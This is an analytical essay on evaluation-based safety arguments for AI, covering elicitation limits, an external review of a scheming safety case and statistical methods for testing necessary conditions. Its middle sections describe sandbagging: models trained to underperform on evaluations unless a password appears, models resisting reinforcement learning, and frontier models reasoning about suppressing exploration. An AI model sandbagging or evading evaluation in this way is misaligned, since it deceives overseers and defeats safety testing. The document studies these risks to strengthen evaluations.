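*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of argument as a diagram. Each point is a capability, and arrows show which capabilities depend on which others. Evaluators design tasks to test these capabilities, estimate how likely the model is to complete each task, and combine the estimates into a probability that it could cause the harm. In practice, evaluators rarely draw the diagram or calculate the probabilities. The paper is about scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the assumptions it identifies also apply to inability arguments about misuse.

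The diagram must include every capability that could lead to the harm. The tests must cover every point in the diagram, unless poor results on the existing tests reliably predict poor results on the missing ones. Balesni and colleagues recommend consulting a wide range of experts and updating the diagram as research advances, but they acknowledge there is "no agreed upon procedure" for making sure it is complete. Consultation makes omissions less likely, but one omitted route is enough to make the conclusion false.

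A model that lacks a capability may still help with an attack that requires it. Barnett and Thiergart note that models can learn from material in the prompt, so a model that is partly competent at several components of a dangerous task might learn the rest while working on it. The user might supply a textbook chapter or a worked example, or correct the model's mistakes. Evaluators who test the model without this help do not measure what it could do for an attacker who provides it.

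The best reply is that the list doesn't have to be complete. Clymer and colleagues require only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, because a route to harm that no attacker will find poses no risk of misuse. This standard is much more reasonable, and evaluators can probably meet it for amateurs. It is harder to meet for a well-funded state, partly because information about what states can do is classified. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a state may have little use for a model less capable than its own experts, unless the model offers automation on a scale that people cannot match. Attackers of every kind also have more time than the red team, which has to finish before the release. They can keep trying for as long as the model is available, using methods others have discovered in the meantime.

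### How much a failure rules out

A model may fail a test of an ability it has because the testers elicited it poorly, as GPT-4 Turbo at first did on CyberSecEval 2. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited the ability.

Even with perfect elicitation, a model that fails every trial may still be able to do the task. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts and could tell when one had worked would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More trials reduce this uncertainty, but they don't rule out that a different elicitation method would have worked on the first attempt.

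According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the aim of an evaluation is to find the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. To be safe, evaluators could put in more effort than any attacker would, but Google DeepMind thinks this is probably too conservative and leaves the right amount open. Goemans and colleagues would let the effort depend on the attacker in the scenario. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, while a sophisticated one calls for repeated rounds of prompting, tool-building and fine-tuning until the gains become small. Even then, a state might have private data that lets it fine-tune the model better than the evaluators could.

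Companies do not always relate their elicitation methods to what an attacker might do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one framework that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools without making this connection. Outsiders may also find the connection hard to check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, because publishing a very effective one would help attackers.

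Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the "gold standard" for showing that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators do the task themselves, or collect good examples of it, and train the model to imitate them. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence of inability than a failed prompt. But the examples have to suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that is best at solving hard physics problems by running simulations. If evaluators train it only on exact mathematical solutions, it will become less likely to use simulations and may do worse than it could have without the training. The method also requires examples, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has any for a type of attack no human has thought of.

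### Models that fail on purpose

A model might hide an ability from evaluators. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines this behaviour, called sandbagging, as deliberately performing worse under evaluation than the model could in other contexts. Sandbagging differs from ordinary failure and from refusing a request for safety reasons. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought it less relevant to misuse than to the risk of AI systems acting on their own.

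Sandbagging can still matter for misuse, because a model that hides an ability from evaluators may reveal it to an attacker after release. The model doesn't need a motive of its own to sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do it.

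Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could catch such models. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models these were by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three, partly because the red team had given the models odd but harmless behaviours. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two correctly.

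More encouragingly, training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been underperforming. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it could not reliably identify which models had been underperforming deliberately. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the evaluator needs a model's best score and does not need to know why its earlier score was lower.

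However, demonstrations of other tasks did not work, so evaluators need a correct example of the task they care about. Such an example is easy to provide for a multiple-choice question but much harder for a long, open-ended project. All the underperforming models also came from one base model, and abilities may be easier to elicit from models that rely on a password than from a model that works out for itself when to hide them.

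*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning, another common method of elicitation, can fail. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that earn a reward, so a model that never tries the right action never learns from it. The researchers trained models to avoid successful actions on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to restore the abilities with reinforcement learning. The models resisted, while still performing well on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly restored the abilities, and monitors could detect the behaviour. A model's failure after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence of inability than its failure after supervised fine-tuning, as Clymer and colleagues had argued two years earlier.

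Those models resisted because the researchers had trained them to. Jang and colleagues also examined current frontier models without such training and found that they sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about how they were being trained. This falls well short of suppressing exploration successfully throughout a training run, but it suggests that the 2024 view of sandbagging as a purely hypothetical problem is out of date.

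Evaluators would like to recognise sandbagging from a model's answers alone. Psychologists test people for faked memory loss with multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, so a score well below chance means the person knows the correct answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform, and found that they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the second option will score close to chance on a balanced test, as if it didn't know the answers. The underlying difficulty, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, which the evaluator may not know.

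### Safety margins and stated assumptions

Most defenders of inability arguments accept that tests can underestimate a model, but say developers should allow for this error. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model cannot do even those, better prompts or software would have to improve it a great deal before it became dangerous. This argument is convincing for a model like GPT-2, which came out in 2019 and could do very little, but less so for a model that already manages most of the intermediate tasks.

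Companies also set margins in terms of training by looking for an early warning sign, such as success at an easier task, and assuming that the dangerous ability will arrive only after some further amount of computing power or some number of months. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap could be smaller than expected, or nonexistent, if a third factor, such as a new elicitation method, produces the warning sign and the dangerous ability together.

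Margins are also somewhat circular, because they are supposed to compensate for errors in the same tests that evaluators use to estimate how far a model is from danger. If poor elicitation has lowered the model's scores on the hard tasks, it may have lowered them on the easy ones too, which would make the margin look wider than it is. Another kind of evidence can help. Balesni and colleagues propose testing a series of models of increasing size, so that an unexplained drop or plateau in a larger model prompts further investigation. This works best when capabilities improve smoothly with size, and some appear not to.

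The other reply is that developers should declare and justify every assumption behind their evaluations, as Barnett and Thiergart propose. Declaring an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true, but it gives critics something specific to check. In 2026, outside reviewers checked the assumptions behind one of the most explicit inability arguments any AI company had published.

### An outside review of a necessity premise

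Google DeepMind published the argument in 2025. It concerned the risk that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro might cause severe harm by scheming, which is a misalignment risk rather than a misuse risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers who each spent about one day a week on the argument for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise not much involved.

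The safety case had two parts. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then argued from failed tests that the model lacked one or the other. If H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is awareness, the argument is:

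if H, then (S and A)

not S, or not A

so not H

The argument is valid, and if severe harm requires both S and A, evidence that either is missing is enough to support the conclusion. The tests can provide evidence only about whether S or A is missing. However well designed they are, they cannot show that severe harm requires both.

The reviewers tested that premise by looking for cases of severe harm without stealth, and found two among ordinary software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both caused severe harm because a single change went through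 a privileged channel and the usual checks failed to stop it, even though nobody was hiding anything.

These examples are weaker than they first appear. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, with a financial threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that. CrowdStrike's outage far exceeded the threshold, but Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm that would significantly affect humanity as a whole, and it could reasonably say that an outage does not qualify. Both cases were also accidents, so they do not refute the claim that a system acting deliberately against its developer would need stealth to get a damaging change past the people who would object.

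They are stronger evidence against a supporting premise. In the safety case, the need for exceptional stealth rests on the claim that humans under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If one careless update can cause such harm, normal oversight is less protective than that claim implies, and a deliberate saboteur might need to deceive a reviewer only once. The reviewers' conclusion that the need for top human-level stealth "is not established" seems right, though they did not show that such stealth is unnecessary.

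The reviewers also read the two works that Google DeepMind had cited for its evidence on situational awareness, which it labelled expert consensus. One supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. The other treats awareness as important for deception, but also describes ways a system can go wrong without any. According to the reviewers, the cited literature shows at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. It does not show that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. For the premise about human oversight, the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, not the "threat modelling and examples" promised in the safety case.

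A model's surroundings may also make up for capabilities it lacks. The reviewers describe scenarios in which an employee gives an AI agent far too much access, or tells it things about the company's systems that it would otherwise have had to discover. They class stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary in these scenarios. The harm could therefore happen even if tests correctly showed that the model lacks both.

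Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with situational awareness would fail any given test half the time. It would fail eleven independent tests in a row about once in 2,000 attempts, but three in a row once in eight. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability that would matter in use.

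They add that industries where a failure could cause severe harm often require evidence that the probability of failure is around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. By the calculation used earlier for 100 failed attempts, establishing it would take about three billion trials without a failure. Buhl and colleagues use a less demanding standard in their sketch, a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Capability tests fall far short of showing that a risk meets either standard.

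The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which they regard as a useful corrective to a developer's bias. Google DeepMind had already listed many of the objections they raised, including sandbagging and the possibility that AI systems would receive weaker oversight than people. The reviewers praise the case for being unusually explicit and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

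Some of these findings do not apply to misuse. A person who misuses a model already has the intention and knows the situation, so the model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness. The software failures are also poor analogies for a biological attack, though they are closer to some kinds of cyberattack. CrowdStrike already had a channel to millions of computers, while someone trying to make a biological weapon has to complete a series of difficult steps without a comparable advantage.

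The weakness in the cited evidence applies more directly to safety frameworks, which set thresholds at particular levels of an ability. Sources that show an ability is relevant to a harm do not show that a particular level of it is necessary. An expert may be right that biological knowledge helps an attacker, but to support a threshold, the expert would also have to explain why an attacker would fail with a model just below it and whatever books, colleagues and other models were available.

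## Ways to test whether a condition is necessary

Researchers in other fields have methods for telling a necessary condition from one that only helps. Political scientists use them to study wars and revolutions, and epidemiologists and courts use related methods to judge whether an exposure caused a disease. Most of these methods need records of the outcome, so they work best for events that have happened several times.

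### Searching for a counterexample

The strict test is to look for a case in which the outcome occurred without the condition. *Analysis of necessity*, a textbook chapter, uses an example from Theda Skocpol's 1979 book on social revolutions, the claim that they happen only where the state has broken down. A single social revolution against a state that had not broken down would refute this claim.

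*The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), by the political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz, defines a necessary condition both as "if the outcome, then the condition" and as "if not the condition, then not the outcome." The two definitions are equivalent but suggest different searches. To test whether state breakdown is necessary for revolution, a researcher can collect revolutions and check whether each state had broken down, or collect working states and check whether any had a revolution. Revolutions are rare, so studying 20 of them is much quicker than looking through centuries of ordinary government for an exception.

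This means choosing cases by their outcome, which political scientists usually learn not to do. Geddes gives the standard warning in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Someone who studies only revolutions may find that they share a feature, but cannot tell whether it is just as common in countries that had no revolution. Dion defends the practice for necessary conditions in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), a translation of a 1998 article. The defence is sound, because the only counterexample to a necessary condition is a case where the outcome occurred without it.

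Choosing cases this way does limit what a researcher can conclude. Geddes tested another of Skocpol's ideas, that foreign threats help cause revolutions, and found that it failed as a strict rule. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), points out that the same data support the idea if it means only that threats make revolution more likely. But Sekhon agrees with Geddes that Skocpol had not provided the data to compare the probability of revolution with and without a foreign threat, which would have to include countries that had no revolution.

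Jason Seawright argued in 2002 that cases without the outcome also help to test necessity itself. A working state that has no revolution could have had one, so the absence of a revolution there is some evidence for Skocpol's claim. In *Watching Your Posterior* (2002), Braumoeller and Goertz call this a fundamental critique of earlier procedures, including their own.

A small calculation partly supports both sides. Suppose a sceptic thinks that only half of all revolutions follow a state breakdown. Each revolution that does follow one doubles the odds that breakdown is necessary, relative to the sceptic's view. If the sceptic also thinks that a working state has a 1% chance of revolution in any decade, each decade that a working state goes without one raises those odds by only about 1%. About 70 such decades provide as much evidence as one revolution that follows a breakdown, but they are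 much easier to find.

A few confirming cases prove little. Ragin, in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006), imagines that three new democracies adopted parliamentary government and all three later failed. If the true failure rate were 65%, all three would still fail about 27% of the time. At that rate, at least 17 out of 20 would fail only about 4% of the time, so 17 failures in 20 are better evidence of a connection, despite the three exceptions. Ragin's example is about a sufficient condition, but the arithmetic is the same for a necessary one.

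### Real exceptions and mistaken ones

Historians may disagree about whether a state had broken down, so an apparent counterexample may be a mistake in the data. Braumoeller and Goertz's 2000 article includes statistical tests that allow for measurement error. Broadly, researchers estimate how often they misclassify a case, then check whether mistakes alone could plausibly explain the exceptions.

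Suppose researchers test whether state breakdown is necessary for revolution by studying 50 revolutions, and they wrongly record the state as intact 5% of the time. Even if breakdown is always necessary, they should expect two or three false counterexamples. They would find eight or more in only about one in 300 such studies, so eight exceptions would be a reason to abandon the claim, but two would not.

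The test cannot distinguish two mistakes from two real exceptions. With so few apparent exceptions, investigating each one is probably better than relying on an average error rate.

Researchers often use correlation in place of these tests, but it is a poor substitute. Dul describes several management studies that state a necessary condition in the introduction, test for a positive association, and treat it as support for necessity. In one, Rubin, Munz and Bommer (2005) found that, among 145 leaders, those who were better at recognising emotions showed more "transformational leadership". They concluded that the ability may be necessary for such leadership, but a relationship that holds on average cannot show this.

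Suppose 50 of 100 people with some ability succeed at a task, as do ten of 100 people without it. The ability is strongly correlated with success (about 0.44), but the ten people who succeed without it are counterexamples to necessity. If instead five of 100 succeed with the ability and none of 100 without it, the correlation falls to about 0.16, but there are no counterexamples. People who have the ability and fail lower the correlation, but any number of them is consistent with the ability being necessary.

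### Conditions that are nearly always present

Some conditions pass the strict test but are uninteresting. Every burglar breathes oxygen, but everyone else does too, so this doesn't help distinguish burglars from other people. Braumoeller and Goertz call such necessary conditions trivial, and also give tests for them.

Ragin describes a trivial necessary condition as one that is strongly present in most cases, whether or not the outcome occurs. Social movements may need people with grievances, but such people almost always exist, so a lack of them rarely prevents a movement from forming. A tolerant political climate is a more informative condition, because governments often repress movements. Ragin also notes that almost all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk, which is not evidence that milk leads to heroin.

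A physically indispensable condition is still trivial in this sense if it is never missing, and its status can change over time. The ability to summarise technical material, one of Meta's examples, is now a trivial condition because practically every chatbot has it, even if attackers need it. Fissile material is still a non-trivial condition for a nuclear weapon because almost nobody has any.

### Measuring how nearly a condition is necessary

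Ragin developed Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA), a method that treats cases as members of sets. Membership can be a matter of degree. A country might belong to the set of states that have broken down with a score of 0.8, where 0 means that it is fully outside the set and 1 that it is fully inside. If X is the condition and Y the outcome, X is necessary when no case has a higher score for Y than for X. QCA measures how closely the data fit this pattern with a consistency score:

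consistency = sum of min(X, Y) ÷ sum of Y

Here min(X, Y) is the smaller of a case's two scores. If Y is never larger than X, the smaller score is always Y, and the consistency is 1. A case in which Y exceeds X lowers the result, and a large excess lowers it more than a near miss. Here are made-up scores for five countries:

| Country | State breakdown (X) | Social revolution (Y) | min(X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
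| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The consistency is 2.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.92. Only country D departs from the pattern, and only slightly. If D's score for state breakdown were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the consistency would fall to about 0.73. Country C, where the state broke down but little revolution followed, does not lower the score.

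Researchers who use QCA usually require a consistency of about 0.9 before they call a condition necessary. Ragin's 2006 article recommends scores as close to 1 as possible and warns that claims become increasingly hard to defend below 0.75, but it does not set a threshold of 0.9.

When every score is 0 or 1, consistency is the share of cases with the outcome that also had the condition. In Dul's Berkeley data, 34 of the 35 students who were admitted had the required test score, so the consistency is 0.97. By the usual benchmark the test score easily counts as necessary, even though one student got in without it. A benchmark of 0.9 would have allowed three such students. The threshold is a convention for describing social patterns, and nobody designed it to show that exceptions are impossible or harmless.

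Consistency is also high for trivial conditions, because if X is close to 1 in every case, min(X, Y) is nearly always Y, whatever the outcome. Ragin therefore adds a second measure, coverage, which divides the same sum of min(X, Y) by the sum of X. Coverage is low when the condition is much more common than the outcome, as with milk and heroin. In the five-country example, coverage is 2.4 ÷ 3.4, or about 0.71.

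Coverage is a less reliable guide to triviality when the outcome is rare. In the Berkeley data, coverage is only 34 ÷ 243, or 0.14, because most applicants with a good score were rejected. Yet the condition was not trivial, since 98 of the 307 rejected applicants lacked the score. For rare outcomes, a more useful measure is the share of cases without the outcome that also lacked the condition.

Neither measure can show that the condition is a cause. Smoke accompanies nearly every forest fire, so it would score close to 1 for consistency, but removing the smoke would not prevent the fire. Ragin warns that "causal connections are not inherent in data" and that researchers need theory and knowledge of the cases to interpret a score. Necessary Condition Analysis, which draws a ceiling line above the data in a scatter plot, has the same limitation.

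### Several combinations that each suffice

Many outcomes can be caused in more than one way. *Causes and Conditions* (1965), by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, addresses this by defining an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Together the three conditions were sufficient, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The short circuit was still not necessary for house fires in general, because an arsonist could have started one.

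The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a similar model of disease in *Causes* (1976), in which each sufficient cause is a pie and each slice is a component cause. The disease occurs when any one pie has all its slices. Removing one slice prevents every case that would have come from that pie, so doctors can prevent some disease without knowing what the other slices are. Removing a slice prevents all cases only if that slice is in every pie. The tuberculosis bacterium is in every pie for tuberculosis, but poor nutrition may be in only some of them.

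Both accounts imply that a factor is necessary for an outcome only if every combination sufficient for that outcome includes it. In "a and (b or c)", the formula given earlier for Google's "minimal set" of capabilities, only a meets this test, while b and c are INUS conditions.

Mackie and Rothman explain what it means to call a condition necessary when there are several routes to an outcome, but they do not give a way to find routes that researchers have missed. Epidemiologists at least see new cases of a disease, which can reveal a combination of causes they had not thought of.

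A factor that is not necessary may still matter a great deal. If nine in ten house fires began with short circuits, better wiring would prevent most of them, even though fires can start in other ways. Political scientists distinguish causes that can substitute for one another from causes that cannot.

### Whether one event was necessary for another

Courts often need to know whether a cause was necessary in one case. A worker who develops a disease after exposure to a chemical does not have to show that nobody gets the disease without it, only that this worker probably would not have. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), defines the probability of necessity (PN) for such questions:

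PN = probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred

The definition involves a counterfactual, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the same worker without the exposure. Statistics from other people can still help. They give the risk ratio (RR), which is the risk of the outcome among people with the exposure divided by the risk among people without it. Under two assumptions,

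PN = 1 − 1/RR.

One assumption is no confounding, meaning people with and without the exposure would otherwise have had the same risk. The other is monotonicity, which here means the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone.

Pearl works through an example from southern Utah, where fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada reached some children more than others. The figures, adapted from earlier published data, are:

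| | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Died of leukaemia | 30 | 16 |
| Survived | 69,130 | 59,010 |

The risk of death was 30 ÷ 69,160, or about 43 in 100,000, at high exposure, and 16 ÷ 59,026, or about 27 in 100,000, at low exposure. The risk ratio is about 1.6, so PN is 1 − 1/1.6, or about 37.5%. At the lower rate, about 19 children in the high-exposure group would have died of leukaemia instead of 30, so the extra exposure accounts for about 11 deaths. For each child who died after high exposure, the estimated chance that they would have survived at low exposure is therefore 11 in 30.

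Either assumption could be wrong. Children exposed to more fallout may also have lived at altitudes with more cosmic radiation, in which case some of the extra deaths would not be due to the fallout. Pearl shows how to adjust for such a difference if researchers have measured it. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland question monotonicity, because doctors use radiation to treat cancer and exposure might conceivably have helped some children survive. If it did, the fallout must have killed more than 11 others to produce the same total.

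Tian and Pearl's (2000) follow-up, also called *Probabilities of causation*, therefore treats 1 − 1/RR as a lower bound when there is no confounding but monotonicity may fail. Courts have often taken a risk ratio above 2 to mean that an exposure more likely than not caused the harm. If there is no confounding, a ratio above 2 does put PN above 50%, but a ratio below 2 puts PN below 50% only if monotonicity also holds.

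Even a perfect experiment may not determine PN. Pearl imagines someone who bets on heads in a fair coin toss and wins a dollar. People win half the time whether they bet on heads or tails, so the risk ratio is 1 and the formula gives 0. But anyone who won by betting on heads would have lost by betting on tails, so PN is 1. If the bookmaker instead ignores the bets and pays out at random, the statistics are identical, but the choice of bet makes no difference and PN is 0. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the game works.

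A second set of data can sometimes make up for this. In another of Pearl's examples, with invented numbers, a drug company runs a trial in which 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. The formula gives a PN of only 12.5%. But among 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who did not.

According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug, or 28 of these 2,000. The 28 deaths among those who avoided the drug account for all of these. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have killed the two who did die. People who choose an exposure can differ greatly from people assigned to it in an experiment, and here the difference raises PN from 12.5% to 100%.

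### In general and in one case

Tian and Pearl describe necessary causation as applying to a specific event. A struck match may have been necessary for a particular fire because there was no other flame or spark nearby, although people start plenty of fires without matches. If a condition is necessary in general, it is necessary in every case that occurs. But a condition that was necessary in every past case may not be necessary in general, because the next case could follow a new route.

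In Pearl's firing squad example, by contrast, two accurate riflemen fire at a prisoner on a captain's order, and the prisoner dies. Each shot was enough to kill, but neither was necessary, because the other would have killed the prisoner anyway. PN is therefore 0 for each shot taken separately. The two shots together still made a difference, because the prisoner would have lived if neither rifleman had fired, so the separate results can't be added to get the combined effect.

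The probability of necessity also concerns the cause of a harm that has already happened, whereas someone deciding whether to permit an exposure wants to know how much harm it will add. In the Utah data, the chance that a randomly chosen child would die of leukaemia if highly exposed, and survive otherwise, is only about 1.6 in 10,000. Both that figure and the 37.5% are correct under Pearl's assumptions. A parent who has lost a child may care most about the 37.5%. To estimate how many deaths another test would add, an official would multiply the smaller figure by the number of children it would expose.

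## Necessary Condition Analysis and its ceiling lines

Companies set thresholds at particular levels of ability, so they need to know whether an attacker requires an ability and, if so, how much of it. Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) is a statistical method for estimating the required level. Jan Dul, of the Rotterdam School of Management, introduced it in the 2016 paper that discusses the Berkeley admissions data. Researchers have since used it in hundreds of articles, in fields from marketing to public health.

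### The empty corner

An NCA study starts with a scatter plot, with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If a high outcome requires a high level of the condition, the upper-left corner should be empty, because cases there would have a high outcome despite a low level of the condition.

Dul illustrates this with 108 sales representatives at a large American food manufacturer. A personality test measured their ambition, and their supervisors rated their ability to sell. A regression line through the middle of the data rises only slightly, and ambition accounts for about 7% of the variation in the ratings. But hardly anyone with low ambition has a high rating. Dul estimates that a rating of 4, where the highest was 5.5, requires an ambition score of at least 30 out of 100. About a fifth of the representatives score below 30. Most of the others don't get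 a 4 either, so ambition is not sufficient.

Regression estimates the average outcome at each level of the condition, while NCA estimates the highest possible outcome. The average can fall as the condition increases even if the ceiling rises. In the same group, people with higher scores for "learning approach" had slightly lower ratings on average, but the upper-left corner of that plot was also empty, meaning that no one with a low score had a high rating.

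Dul distinguishes necessity "in kind" (ambition is necessary for sales ability) from necessity "in degree" (an ambition score of 30 is necessary for a sales ability rating of 4). A capability threshold depends on a claim about necessity in degree, because nearly every model has some knowledge of biology and the company setting the threshold has to decide how much is dangerous.

### Drawing the ceiling

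The ceiling line is the estimated border between the empty corner and the rest of the plot. NCA has two default ways to draw it, both based on the free disposal hull, a technique economists use to compare the efficiency of producers.

The first default, CE-FDH (ceiling envelopment with free disposal hull), is a staircase. It starts at the left edge, at the highest outcome among the cases with the lowest level of the condition. The line runs right until it reaches a level of the condition at which some case has a higher outcome, then goes straight up to that case. It repeats these steps until it reaches the right edge, so every case lies on or below it. The cases at its corners are called "peers", and no other case achieves as high an outcome as a peer with as little of the condition.

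The other default, CR-FDH (ceiling regression with free disposal hull), is a straight line. The researcher fits it to the peers alone, using ordinary regression. Because the line runs through the middle of the peers, a few cases usually end up above it.

Dul recommends the staircase when there are few cases, when the border is clearly not straight, or when the condition or outcome has only a few levels, such as low, medium and high. The straight line suits data with a fairly straight border and variables that have many levels. According to *Data analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to NCA, researchers who have not chosen a line in advance may do so after looking at the plot. This is practical, but it lets them choose the line that gives the result they prefer.

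Neither ceiling uses cases far below it. Dul defends this with a simulation in a 2026 book on the method. Adding 50 cases to the lower-right corner of a plot lowered a ceiling drawn by quantile regression, which uses all the data, but hardly affected ceilings based only on the upper cases. This makes sense, because people who have plenty of ambition and sell badly provide no information about how well someone without ambition could sell. The disadvantage is that a few cases determine the result.

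### Measuring the empty area

The effect size, d, is the empty area above the ceiling divided by the area that could have held cases:

d = C ÷ S

C is the ceiling zone, the area above the line. S is the scope, a rectangle that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each variable. Researchers can take these values from their data or use the theoretical limits.

Sorjonen and Melin (2019), in *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*, give a simple example with a condition and an outcome that both run from 1 to 9. When the condition is at 1, the outcome cannot exceed 3. Each extra unit of the condition raises the limit by one, until it reaches 9 when the condition is at 7. The staircase then leaves these gaps below the top of the plot:

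| Condition | Highest possible outcome | Gap below 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 to 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 to 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 to 9 | 9 | 0 |

Each gap above zero is one unit wide, so the empty area is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. The whole plot measures 8 by 8, or 64. So d is 21 ÷ 64, or 0.328.

Dul suggests calling an effect size (d) small below 0.1, medium from 0.1 to 0.3, large from 0.3 to 0.5 and very large above that, though he accepts that such general labels are "disputable". For researchers who want a yes-or-no answer, he proposes rejecting the claim of necessity when d is below 0.1. He collected more than 150 effect sizes from different studies. About half were below 0.1, and only a tenth were large.

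The choice of ceiling can change whether an effect counts as medium or large. In the example, all the peers lie on the line y = x + 2. The area above that line is a triangle of 18 units, which gives a d of 0.281, a medium effect instead of a large one. In Dul's data on individualism and innovation in 28 countries, d is 0.42 with the staircase and 0.31 with the straight line, and two countries lie above the straight line.

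d can also be low when a condition is strictly required for the highest outcomes, which matter most to someone worried about catastrophes. Suppose that on the same 1-to-9 scales, anyone could reach an outcome of 8, but outcomes above 8 required a condition of at least 5. Only four of the 64 units would be empty, so d would be 0.06. By Dul's cut-off, a researcher would reject the claim of necessity, even though nobody could achieve the highest outcomes without the condition.

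Researchers also report the accuracy of the ceiling, which is the percentage of cases on or below it. The staircase always has an accuracy of 100%. For other ceilings, Dul uses a benchmark of 95%, which he describes as arbitrary. Accuracy is a poor check when the outcome is rare, because every case without the outcome counts towards it. If five people in 1,000 achieve something and all five do so without the supposedly necessary condition, the accuracy is still 99.5%.

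### Reading off a requirement

The ceiling gives the highest outcome possible at each level of the condition. If f is the ceiling, then

Y ≤ f(X).

To find what an outcome requires, researchers read the ceiling the other way round. *NCA’s mathematical backgrounds*, another chapter of the online guide, expresses this as

if Y = y, then X ≥ f⁻¹(y).

Here f⁻¹(y), the inverse of the ceiling at y, is the lowest level of the condition at which the ceiling reaches y. In the worked example, an outcome of 7 requires a condition of at least 5, and an outcome of 9 requires at least 7. An outcome of 3 or less requires only the minimum level of the condition. Someone with a condition of 5 may have an outcome far below 7.

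A bottleneck table lists these requirements for several outcomes and conditions at once. Here is part of Dul's table for the sales representatives, with all figures as percentages of the observed range:

| Sales ability | Ambition | Sociability | Interpersonal sensitivity | Learning approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None needed | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| 60 | 17 | None needed | 3 | 1 |
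| 80 | 42 | 48 | 27 | 35 |
| 100 | 67 | 98 | 51 | 68 |

To reach a target of 80, a representative needs at least the listed level of all four traits. Extra ambition does not make up for a sociability score of 40. For a target of 60, sociability is not necessary, and for a target of 40, none of the traits is. Whether a trait is necessary therefore depends on how high the target is, much as an attacker may need less help to kill 50 people than to kill thousands. A later version of the table includes only ambition and sociability, the two traits for which the researchers found theoretical support, an effect size (d) above 0.1 and statistical significance.

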